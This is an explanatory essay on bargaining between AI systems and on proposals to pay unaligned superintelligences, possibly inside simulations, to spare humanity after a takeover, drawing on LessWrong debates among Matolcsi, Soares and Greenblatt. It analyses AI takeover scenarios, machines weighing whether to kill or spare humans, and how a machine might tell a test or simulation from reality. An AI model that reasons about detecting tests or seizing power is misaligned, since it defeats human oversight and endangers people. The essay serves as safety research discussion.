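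Conditional commitments have a similar weakness. In the 60 per cent case, each AI system could promise to reduce its demand if it finds that the other's is incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the other could exploit this promise by demanding more, so each may prefer an unconditional demand. If the systems can read each other's code, they can verify cooperative commitments, but Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that this may also make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

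A third idea is to refuse unfair demands some of the time. Suppose an agent thinks an even split is fair and the other side demands 60 per cent. If the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the other side gets slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more. The agent averages about 33, when it could have had 40 by always accepting. But the loss is in proportion to the disagreement. The two machines that differed over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would fight only about 2 per cent of the time.

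This is a large improvement on certain war, but it deters only if the other side responds to incentives. A rival could use the same method, treating 60 per cent as its fair share and punishing anyone who refuses it. Each side would then be trying to train the other, and neither has an obvious reason to yield first.

### Safe Pareto improvements

It may be possible to make a clash less harmful without settling who is right. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want to annex a desert full of oil and fear the war that would follow if both insisted. A safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that each side does at least as well as it would have in the original, however they would have played it.

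Comparing two games normally requires knowing how people will play them. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) ask whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The answer depends on who would swerve, and each may expect the other to. A safe improvement avoids this question by keeping the original game's strategic structure.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken. The first player's payoff comes first:

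| What the players do | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves each player's incentives unchanged, so the players should make the same moves they would have made in the old game. Nobody does worse in any outcome, and a crash now gives each player -2 instead of -9.

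The extra value comes from a move that the second player would not make alone, which is to concede outright in the original game. This gives the first player 8 and the second player 0, but the two can commit in advance to use the move and share the gains. If the first dares and the second swerves in the new game, the second concedes in the original one and the first transfers 3 to the second, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both dare in the new game, they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that they crash in the original game and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.

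Machines that haven't met can't sign a joint commitment like this. Each could instead adopt a renegotiation clause that takes effect only if the other has one too, much as the programs in program equilibrium respond to each other's code. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, one agent demands 50 per cent, another demands 80, and one of them triggers a doomsday device. If both have the clause, they make the same demands as before and still fail to agree, but they compete for control without using the device.

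DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define such improvements more generally and use renegotiation to construct them. Under their assumptions, each agent does at least as well as if it had conceded everything the other side demanded. In the 60 per cent case, each machine would get at least 40 even after a clash. But making clashes less harmful could encourage a machine to demand 60 every time, or even 80. The Center expects agents to join only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and it hasn't settled how they would check this. The clauses in the two machines must also propose the same improvement, so machines that have never met must still coordinate, though a mistake does them less harm than before.

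The Center thinks that advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. But it worries that the systems, or the people who build them, could accidentally rule out these improvements through an earlier commitment. That worry is reasonable in the case of 9-tsiak, whose hasty promises included no clause allowing for them.

### A solution that its author partly withdrew

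In April 2025 a LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) don't need to rush to commit. According to the post, an agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, so it can take its time as long as it refuses to simulate the other until it has finished. If both agents do this, neither can threaten the other into submission, and each has good reason to choose moderate terms that are likely to fit with the other's.

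The post adds a rule to limit the damage if the terms overlap slightly. Suppose each side claims 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then destroys a further half a per cent for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. Without the further punishment, an agent could claim 70 per cent and lose nothing when the other side resisted. If both sides claimed 60 per cent and followed the same rule, each would be left with 20 per cent, which is bad but better than the nothing they would get without the rule.

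The author soon became less sure. In a note dated 13 April, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while still thinking. Three days later, the author reported a flaw that might be fatal and withdrew the claim that agents can easily resist influence by not simulating each other. The only claim left was that the rule stops a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

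The flaw concerns agents that make themselves like a rock with an ultimatum written on it. A careful agent could generally refuse to yield to such agents but make an exception for any that became rocks without knowing about the exception. The exception seems to help the careful agent, because it avoids pointless fights without rewarding anyone for anticipating its weakness. But it also lets agents that commit blindly and stubbornly do well, so the race to commit can begin again. A commenter argued that refusing the rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, and so makes such decisions rarer. The author thought this explanation might be better than the original, but remained unsure that these races end fairly.

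### Agreeing on a minimum

The stakes are lower if the machines don't try to divide everything. The conditional rule, under which a winner spares a loser that would have spared it, can include an amount. The winner leaves the loser whatever share the loser would have left it, up to a maximum that the winner chose in advance. The machines don't have to guess the same number, because if one chooses 10 per cent and the other chooses 1 per cent, both are bound to 1 per cent.

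Neither machine gains by choosing strategically, either. Suppose a machine with square-root utility would most like the loser to get 1 per cent, and sets that as its maximum. If its rival has set a higher maximum, 1 per cent applies. If its rival has set a lower one, the rival's figure applies, and the machine could change it only by going lower still, which it doesn't want. Its best choice is therefore 1 per cent whatever the rival does, and committing first gives it no advantage. So machines have no reason to race to set the amount, at least if they follow the matching rule.

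A bully could still refuse to follow it. Suppose the odds are even and a rival that wins will leave 1 per cent only to machines that would have left it much more. A machine with square-root utility would, if it had to, promise up to 19 per cent in return for being left that 1 per cent after a defeat. Giving in to such demands would encourage more of them, so Soares's argument for refusing applies here too, with the same uncertainties.

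But failing to agree on mercy does much less harm than failing to agree on a division. The two machines that both demanded 60 per cent lost everything. If two machines can't agree on a minimum share for the loser, the stronger takes everything, as it would have anyway, and each machine loses only the insurance. With even odds and a 1 per cent minimum, each machine's expected utility falls from 0.547 to 0.5.

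The matching rule still requires the winner to find out what share the loser would have left it, and the two may measure shares differently. One might count stars while the other counts usable energy, and 1 per cent of the stars could be much more or less than 1 per cent of the energy. In a full division, each side might take that difference for cheating and fight over it. Under the matching rule, the winner makes the conversion after the contest, and an error changes how much the loser receives without starting another war.

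## Announced offers and rewards inside simulations

A machine can adopt the matching rule without telling anyone. In other versions of the open deal, someone publishes a promise to any later agent that behaves in a certain way. People can write one today, before any superintelligence exists, and leave it where future machines are likely to read it.

Like 9-tsiak's farmers, humans facing a hostile superintelligence that has already won have nothing to offer. But nobody knows yet whether the first superintelligence on Earth will be aligned, which here means that it shares its makers' goals. If there are many civilisations like this one, some may build an aligned superintelligence where others fail. Those that succeed would have enough resources to reward machines elsewhere for sparing their own makers.

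### Offers to readers who do not exist yet

A machine that thinks it may be inside a simulation has a reason to please whoever runs the simulation, and this can restrain the machine even if its world is real. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces this idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it in 2007 on SL4, an online message board. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* mentions it briefly under the name "anthropic capture", where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about which of many possible observers one is.

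Turchin (2021) addresses *Message to Any Future AI* directly to the machine, primarily an unfriendly one. He says it has several "instrumental reasons" not to exterminate humanity, meaning reasons that serve its own goals. He also asks it to use the latest version of the message he has authorised, which was 0.79 by September 2021. Revisions are awkward for an open deal, which is supposed to have fixed terms, because a machine that finds an old copy may keep to terms that nobody still offers.

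A civilisation could also send its terms to alien civilisations that have not yet arisen. The message might promise mercy to every recipient that commits to mercy and threaten to punish those that do not. The promise alone is an ordinary open deal. An agent that refuses threats would ignore the threat if carrying it out would leave the sender worse off. Two senders with different terms could also each threaten to punish anyone who adopts the other's terms, so no recipient could satisfy both. Recipients also have to consider whether the sender will still exist when they meet it, because it can neither reward nor punish them if it died out while the message was travelling.

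### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's proposal relies on rewards and asks for very little. It works as follows:

1. In some worlds, humans build an aligned superintelligence, and their descendants come to control a large part of the universe.
2. The descendants use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build their first superintelligence. They only have to fool a young machine that is just capable of taking over its world. If computer simulations aren't good enough, they can use physical planets under a false sky, like the one in Alexander's story.
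3. In some of the simulations, an unaligned machine takes over. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous machine, otherwise leave the humans alone, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this *before* it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation.
4. If the machine complies, the descendants reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. If it harms the humans or investigates its world first, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

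A machine that takes over a real world doesn't know that its world is real. Let q be the chance it gives to being in one of these simulations. If it values every planet equally, sparing the humans gains it 10 planets with probability q and loses it one planet with probability 1 − q. Sparing them is better when

10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11

which is about 9 per cent. In general, a reward of r planets for giving up c planets works when q is above c/(c + r). Matolcsi expects q to be well above the threshold, because each successful civilisation can run many simulations. Once the machine has rewritten itself, it is free to conquer the rest of the universe. As it does so, it will become more and more confident that its world is real, but by then it can no longer go back on its promise.

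A machine that seems to have won may have won only inside a simulation, so it still has something to insure against, unlike the winner of an ordinary mercy bargain. Even a causal agent can accept the offer, because if it is in a simulation, sparing the humans *causes* the reward.

The threshold for q is much lower for machines with diminishing returns. Suppose a machine's utility grows with the square root of its holdings, and it would otherwise control 10²² planets. The last planet adds so little utility that the machine should spare the humans if q is above roughly one in 600 billion.

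Matolcsi hopes to get more from a machine that wants only to survive. In a simulation, he would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an aligned successor that protected it, give it a 50 per cent chance if it merely spared the humans, and give it at most 25 per cent if it harmed them. Such a machine gives up almost nothing by handing over power, so even a small q should be enough. A commenter pointed out that anyone else who can run simulations could make the same machine competing offers, and Matolcsi agreed that this made the larger bargain less likely to work.

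### Who pays

For every Earth that a machine spares in a world where humans fail, humans in worlds where they succeed give up several planets that they could have used themselves. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the most total happiness. He favors it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. People who feel as he does could give up some of their own share of the resources without persuading the utilitarians, and he says that he would contribute.

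Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubted that such a promise could bind anyone. Matolcsi himself expected that after a million years of safety he would no longer feel the fear that makes the trade attractive now. Dai compared him to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich. Matolcsi replied that an adult might keep a childhood vow to spend one part in a hundred million on toys. Dai answered that small gifts are easy today because an extra dollar matters little to a rich person, whereas future utilitarians may value the last planet as much as the first. Like the winning machine in the mercy bargain, the humans would have to keep their promise after learning that they hadn't needed the protection it offered.

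Turchin, who also commented on the post, thought doubt about the promise wouldn't ruin the offer. He suggested that a young machine, which won't know what the descendants decide either, would put the chance of payment at one half. The reward is then worth 5 planets on average, which raises the threshold for q from 1/11 to 1/6.

Another commenter, Buck, advised Matolcsi to commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme later, because such deals might expose people to blackmail. In response, Matolcsi softened his promise, saying he would support something like the scheme if the cost stayed small and no serious new objection appeared. This is sensible, but a machine reading the post learns only what he is likely to do and has to guess the terms.

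### Counting worlds instead of copies

The calculation of q makes it seem that the descendants can strengthen their position by running more simulations. Soares argued in the comments that the number of copies makes no difference to a machine that cares about the outside world. Let s be the share of worlds in which the makers succeed, and let R be the total number of planets that each successful civilisation pays to machines of this kind. A policy of sparing the makers costs the machine one planet in each world where they fail, so the policy pays when

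s × R > 1 − s

A million simulations with a reward of 10 planets each are therefore equivalent to one simulation with a reward of 10 million planets. The earlier calculation agrees. If each successful civilisation runs N simulations, then q = sN / (sN + 1 − s), and the condition 10q > 1 − q becomes 10N × s > 1 − s, so extra simulations help only by adding 10 planets each to the total reward.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, said that a victorious machine could also simulate its own youth, to reassure young machines that they could ignore the human offer. It would usually have far more resources than the few humans who succeed. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources and that the real competition is over rewards. A machine with linear utility has no reason to give up more than one planet to gain one, while some humans would give up many planets to save Earth. Bushnaq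 also doubted that an arms race of simulations would change the outcome. He expected a bargain to leave humans a share on the order of p, their small chance of winning, which might support them for a billion years or only for an hour. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a hundred-millionth of the resources should be enough to keep humans alive.

Matolcsi still wants the simulations because the first machine to take over may not follow an updateless decision theory. A machine that follows causal decision theory has no reason to accept the offer unless it thinks it may be in a simulation. His critics replied that such a machine would be easy to exploit, since anyone who simulated it often enough could take everything it had. Matolcsi thought the machine might consider human simulators first, in which case its later bad deals wouldn't undo its promise to spare Earth.

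### The cost of delay

A machine that spares the people on Earth may lose much more than one planet. The fastest way to colonise the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites an estimate by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. The loss could be greater if alien civilisations are expanding towards Earth. Matolcsi reckons that the nearest are at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would probably have arrived already. On that basis, a year's delay would lose the machine at most about one part in a hundred million.

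He would pay one part in ten million, ten times the loss. That is the same ratio as ten planets for one, so it works for a linear machine when s is above 1/11. If success is rarer, the winners must pay more:

| Share of worlds where the makers succeed | Planets needed to match the loss of one | Share of winners' resources needed to match a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.000001% |
| 1 in 11 | 10 | 0.00001% |
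| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.001% |
| 1 in a million | about a million | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100 million | everything |

These figures assume that successful and unsuccessful civilisations would control equal amounts. At odds of one in a billion, the winners could still easily buy one planet, but buying a year's delay would take ten times what they owned. Matolcsi acknowledges that trade becomes difficult at such odds if keeping people alive delays the machine by a year.

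He also suggests the machine might lose little by waiting. Before it builds cleverer successors or sends out probes, it needs to make sure they will share its goals, and it could use that time to build its factories on Mars. One commenter objected that while the machine waits, someone might build a rival or an asteroid might hit it. This objection is stronger for a machine that hasn't yet secured its position.

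### Other simulators, other wishes

*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* considers a cruder plan, in which humans ask a machine for half the universe and promise to use part of that half to simulate and reward it. If the reward is 1 per cent of the universe, the machine ends up with 0.51 of the universe if it agrees and all of it if it refuses. The plan fails because the humans are only offering to return a little of what the machine would have given them. Matolcsi agrees, but in his version the reward comes from worlds where humans succeeded without the machine's help, and it is larger than what he asks the machine for.

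Soares also asks why simulators should reward kindness to humans in particular. They might prefer machines that pursue their own goals well, or that make corkscrews as well as paperclips. The answer matters for the break-even point. Suppose the machine gives a chance m to simulators who pay 10 planets for mercy and a chance n to simulators who pay 10 planets for ruthlessness. Mercy is then better when

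10 × (m − n) > 1 − m − n

With m at 30 per cent, the machine should spare the humans if n is 20 per cent, but not if n is 27 per cent.

Matolcsi replies that a machine on an Earth about to build superintelligence should think first of simulators descended from that Earth. Humans among them would have at least as good a reason to recreate the moment as unaligned machines would. He published the proposal partly so that a future machine would read it and conclude that civilisations like this one do make such offers. These arguments give him a plausible case that m is larger than n, though he concedes that a machine might find so many possible simulators that it stops trying to please any of them.

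One commenter asked why humans shouldn't then worry about simulators descended from crows, who might reward people for treating crows well. Matolcsi thought the cases differed because some of the people who may one day run his simulations will remember fearing that they would lose a war against machines and wishing for a way to protect their families if they did, while no crow of 50 million years ago felt this way about primates.

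The machine might also discover that its world is real. Soares points out that a simulation made by present-day humans would contain much less computing power than reality, and that a real stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades would be hard to fake. These are good reasons to reject the idea of a simulation run by humans today, but they are weaker against one run by the descendants in Matolcsi's scheme, who have the resources of many galaxies and can interfere with the machine's senses. In his third step, Matolcsi also tells the machine to make its promise before it investigates.

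Matolcsi wants everyone he creates, including the machines, to end up glad to exist. If the descendants have the same scruple, a permanently miserable machine could infer that they would not have created it, conclude that its world is real, and kill the humans. Matolcsi would accept that risk rather than create miserable machines. Some machines would also want to do terrible things with their 10 planets, so he would look for a substitute that both sides could accept. For example, a machine that loved fox-hunting might get 30 planets and robot foxes.

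### Seventy-five coincidences

Soares thinks that the winners may be far too rare to provide the reward. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success needn't think that it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches leading from the present. The outcome may already be almost certain, and look open only because the person doesn't know enough. In a calculation that Matolcsi quotes, Soares supposes that success would now take 75 even-odds quantum coincidences. Humanity would then succeed in a fraction 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches, or about one in 4 × 10²², and the winners would struggle to secure a single star for the losers even if they gave away everything they had.

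Matolcsi doesn't believe the fraction is so small, and sees no need to start counting from the present. The winners could belong to a branch that split off 200 years ago, if their civilisation was similar enough to have the same fears and make the same offer. Soares sees a trade-off. People in a branch that split off at the last moment would care most about the dead, but almost none of those branches survive. Earlier branches include more survivors, but those survivors have many more lost civilisations to save and less reason to choose this one.

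The two also argued over what 2⁻⁷⁵ would mean for Soares's own work. Small accidents, such as whether a researcher falls ill, already make some branches luckier than others. Matolcsi calculated that if success were as insensitive to luck as Soares suggested, a year of Soares's safety research could improve the odds by only about 2⁻⁶². Soares answered that it is still worth acting when the outcome is fixed but unknown. He also said he had never meant 75 as an estimate, only as the point beyond which the winners would have too little to trade for a star. His best guess was that success would now take more than 75 coincidences, but that fewer would very likely have been enough 50 years ago.

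That last concession helps Matolcsi considerably. Branches that split off 50 years ago contain many of the same people, and his offer requires only that the payers have similar reasons for paying, not that payer and beneficiary be exact copies.

A further objection was that the winners wouldn't know which machines to reward. Some lost civilisations might have built a paperclip maximiser and others a machine that wants gold obelisks. Matolcsi's answer is that each successful civilisation can pick one kind of machine at random to simulate and reward. If there are k equally common kinds, only 1/k of the winners reward any given kind, but that kind also makes sacrifices in only 1/k of the failed worlds. The two factors cancel, so the condition for sparing the humans is unchanged.

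Soares then argued that the winners would choose from so wide a range of plausible machines that they might simulate vast numbers that no real civilisation ever built. A real machine should therefore consider it extremely unlikely that it was among those simulated. Matolcsi replied that the machine can't work out which machines are real any better than the winners can. He imagined that makers succeed half the time and run two simulations each time they do. For every two worlds, there are then two simulated machines and one real one, so a machine that knows only this should put the chance of being simulated at 2/3. Learning that its planet has a certain gravity or that its makers have two eyes shouldn't change this estimate, because these details would be as surprising in a simulated world as in a real one.

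They began arranging a bet on this point, with judges, but Soares changed his mind while they were settling the terms. He called his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect" and accepted that machines should take such trades if they can't tell simulation from reality. He still thought the scheme needlessly complicated. Instead of hiding from a machine and paying it two stars for sparing its makers on one, he argued, aliens could show themselves and buy the makers from it. Matolcsi wanted to use simulations as well, because they might protect humans even when the machine could see that no friendly aliens were within reach.

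### Whether the reckless can buy insurance

Greenblatt preferred to describe the arrangement as insurance between civilisations that don't yet know whether they will succeed. In his simplest example, three planets each face an independent 50 per cent chance that a machine takes over. Each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying. If the planets that stay in control give those resources to the machines on the others in return for sparing the inhabitants, everyone survives unless machines take over all three, so the chance of dying falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

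In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares granted that civilisations should agree to the bargain if they had no better option. But he expected the competent ones to think a little longer, realise that they were competent, and leave. He wrote that nobody shares cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. Other people might donate to his treatment, but that would be charity. The smoking stands for a civilisation's recklessness, and the tumour for its approaching death by AI.

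Greenblatt replied that a person would want to join the pool at the age of ten, before starting to smoke. He imagined that each planet could work out by thinking further whether its risk was 99.99999 per cent or 0.0000001 per cent, but had not yet done so. At that stage, every planet would rather make an agreement than think further. He compared this to the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi.

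Soares objected to treating his decision theory as a matter of promises made in ignorance. He compared the insurance to a contract that becomes void if the customer reads the small print. He argued that an agent can reasonably ignore a distant digit of pi because little else in its thinking depends on it, but a civilisation's competence affects how well it reasons about everything, including whether to join. Competent civilisations would be right to suspect that the others were trying to exploit them, and would have better uses for their resources, such as insuring against rogue groups at home.

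Another commenter pointed out that the rewards would come from the aligned superintelligence that a successful civilisation builds, not from the civilisation itself. The superintelligence's reasoning needn't depend on how competent its makers were. It could set that fact aside, much as it would a digit of pi. This is a good answer to the complaint about small print, but it doesn't show that the superintelligence would choose to set the fact aside. As with other updateless bargains, that depends on the prior it uses to judge its policy.

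Greenblatt also denied that the pool depended on tricking anyone into joining. Its members could all be civilisations that looked about as competent as this one. Even if the problem turned out to be very hard, he expected more than one in a thousand of them to keep control of their future. If only one in a thousand did, each winner would have 999 losers to save. If each rescue took a hundred-millionth of a civilisation's resources, a winner would use about 0.001 per cent of its own.

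Soares's most serious remaining objection was that the members might all fail together. If alignment is beyond every civilisation of this kind, enlarging the pool only adds members that will also fail. He also thought that other buyers might outbid the pool, and that alien rescuers might not provide what humans wanted. Greenblatt guessed that the insurance had about a 35 per cent chance of mattering on his own view of the risks, and 20 per cent on Soares's. They were left disagreeing about how closely failures are correlated, which nobody can observe from a single planet.

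### Tests that tamper with reasoning

If a machine becomes convinced that its makers could never have succeeded, it has no reason to expect a reward from their descendants. Matolcsi suggests that the descendants could plant this conviction in some of the machines they simulate, so that a real machine that reached the same conclusion couldn't fully trust it. He isn't sure that tampering with a creature's mind is permissible.

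Suppose a machine calculates that its makers had practically no chance, but allows a 1 per cent chance that it is in a simulation where someone planted that result. If it values planets linearly, it should spare the humans for any reward above 99 planets.

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak agents*, generalizes this doubt. A karma test is a simulation that checks how a strong agent treats weak ones. In a logical counterfactual simulation, even logical facts could appear different from what they are. A machine might therefore deduce that it is the strongest agent in existence and still have to wonder whether its logic was part of the test. This would help persuade machines that are already sure no rival could beat them, which are the hardest to persuade.

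But a machine that doubts its logic this thoroughly loses its reason to be merciful. It needs logic to infer that testers exist, that they care about the weak and that they will reward mercy. If all its reasoning is suspect, testers who reward cruelty are as believable as testers who reward kindness, and the possible rewards cancel out. Matolcsi's narrower version avoids this problem because the machine doubts only one calculation and still trusts its reasoning about who would want to mislead it.

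### Why one planet is easier to buy than half a universe

Soares and his critics came closest to agreement on the size of the share. He first criticised Matolcsi's scheme as though the machine had to give up its whole universe. Greenblatt pointed out that it needed to give up only one planet's worth of resources. Soares then added a correction saying that this made the deal worthwhile, although he still doubted that the surviving humans could deliver what they offered or that theirs would be the best offer.

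The formula for counting worlds shows how much the size of the request matters. Suppose winners and losers control equal resources, and the winners succeed in a share s of worlds. Winners who trade away everything they have can get at most a share s/(1−s) of what the losing side's machines control. To get half, they would have to succeed in at least one world in three, and at one in three they would keep nothing for themselves. If they succeed in one world in a million, they can get at most about a millionth, which is still an enormous number of planets.

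The small reward also limits what the offer can prevent. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people a machine kills while taking over. But a machine competing for a whole universe would readily give up a few planets to improve its chances of winning. He thinks it would have no reason to attack Papua New Guinea with nuclear weapons, but if destroying the United States helped it win, his offer wouldn't stop it.
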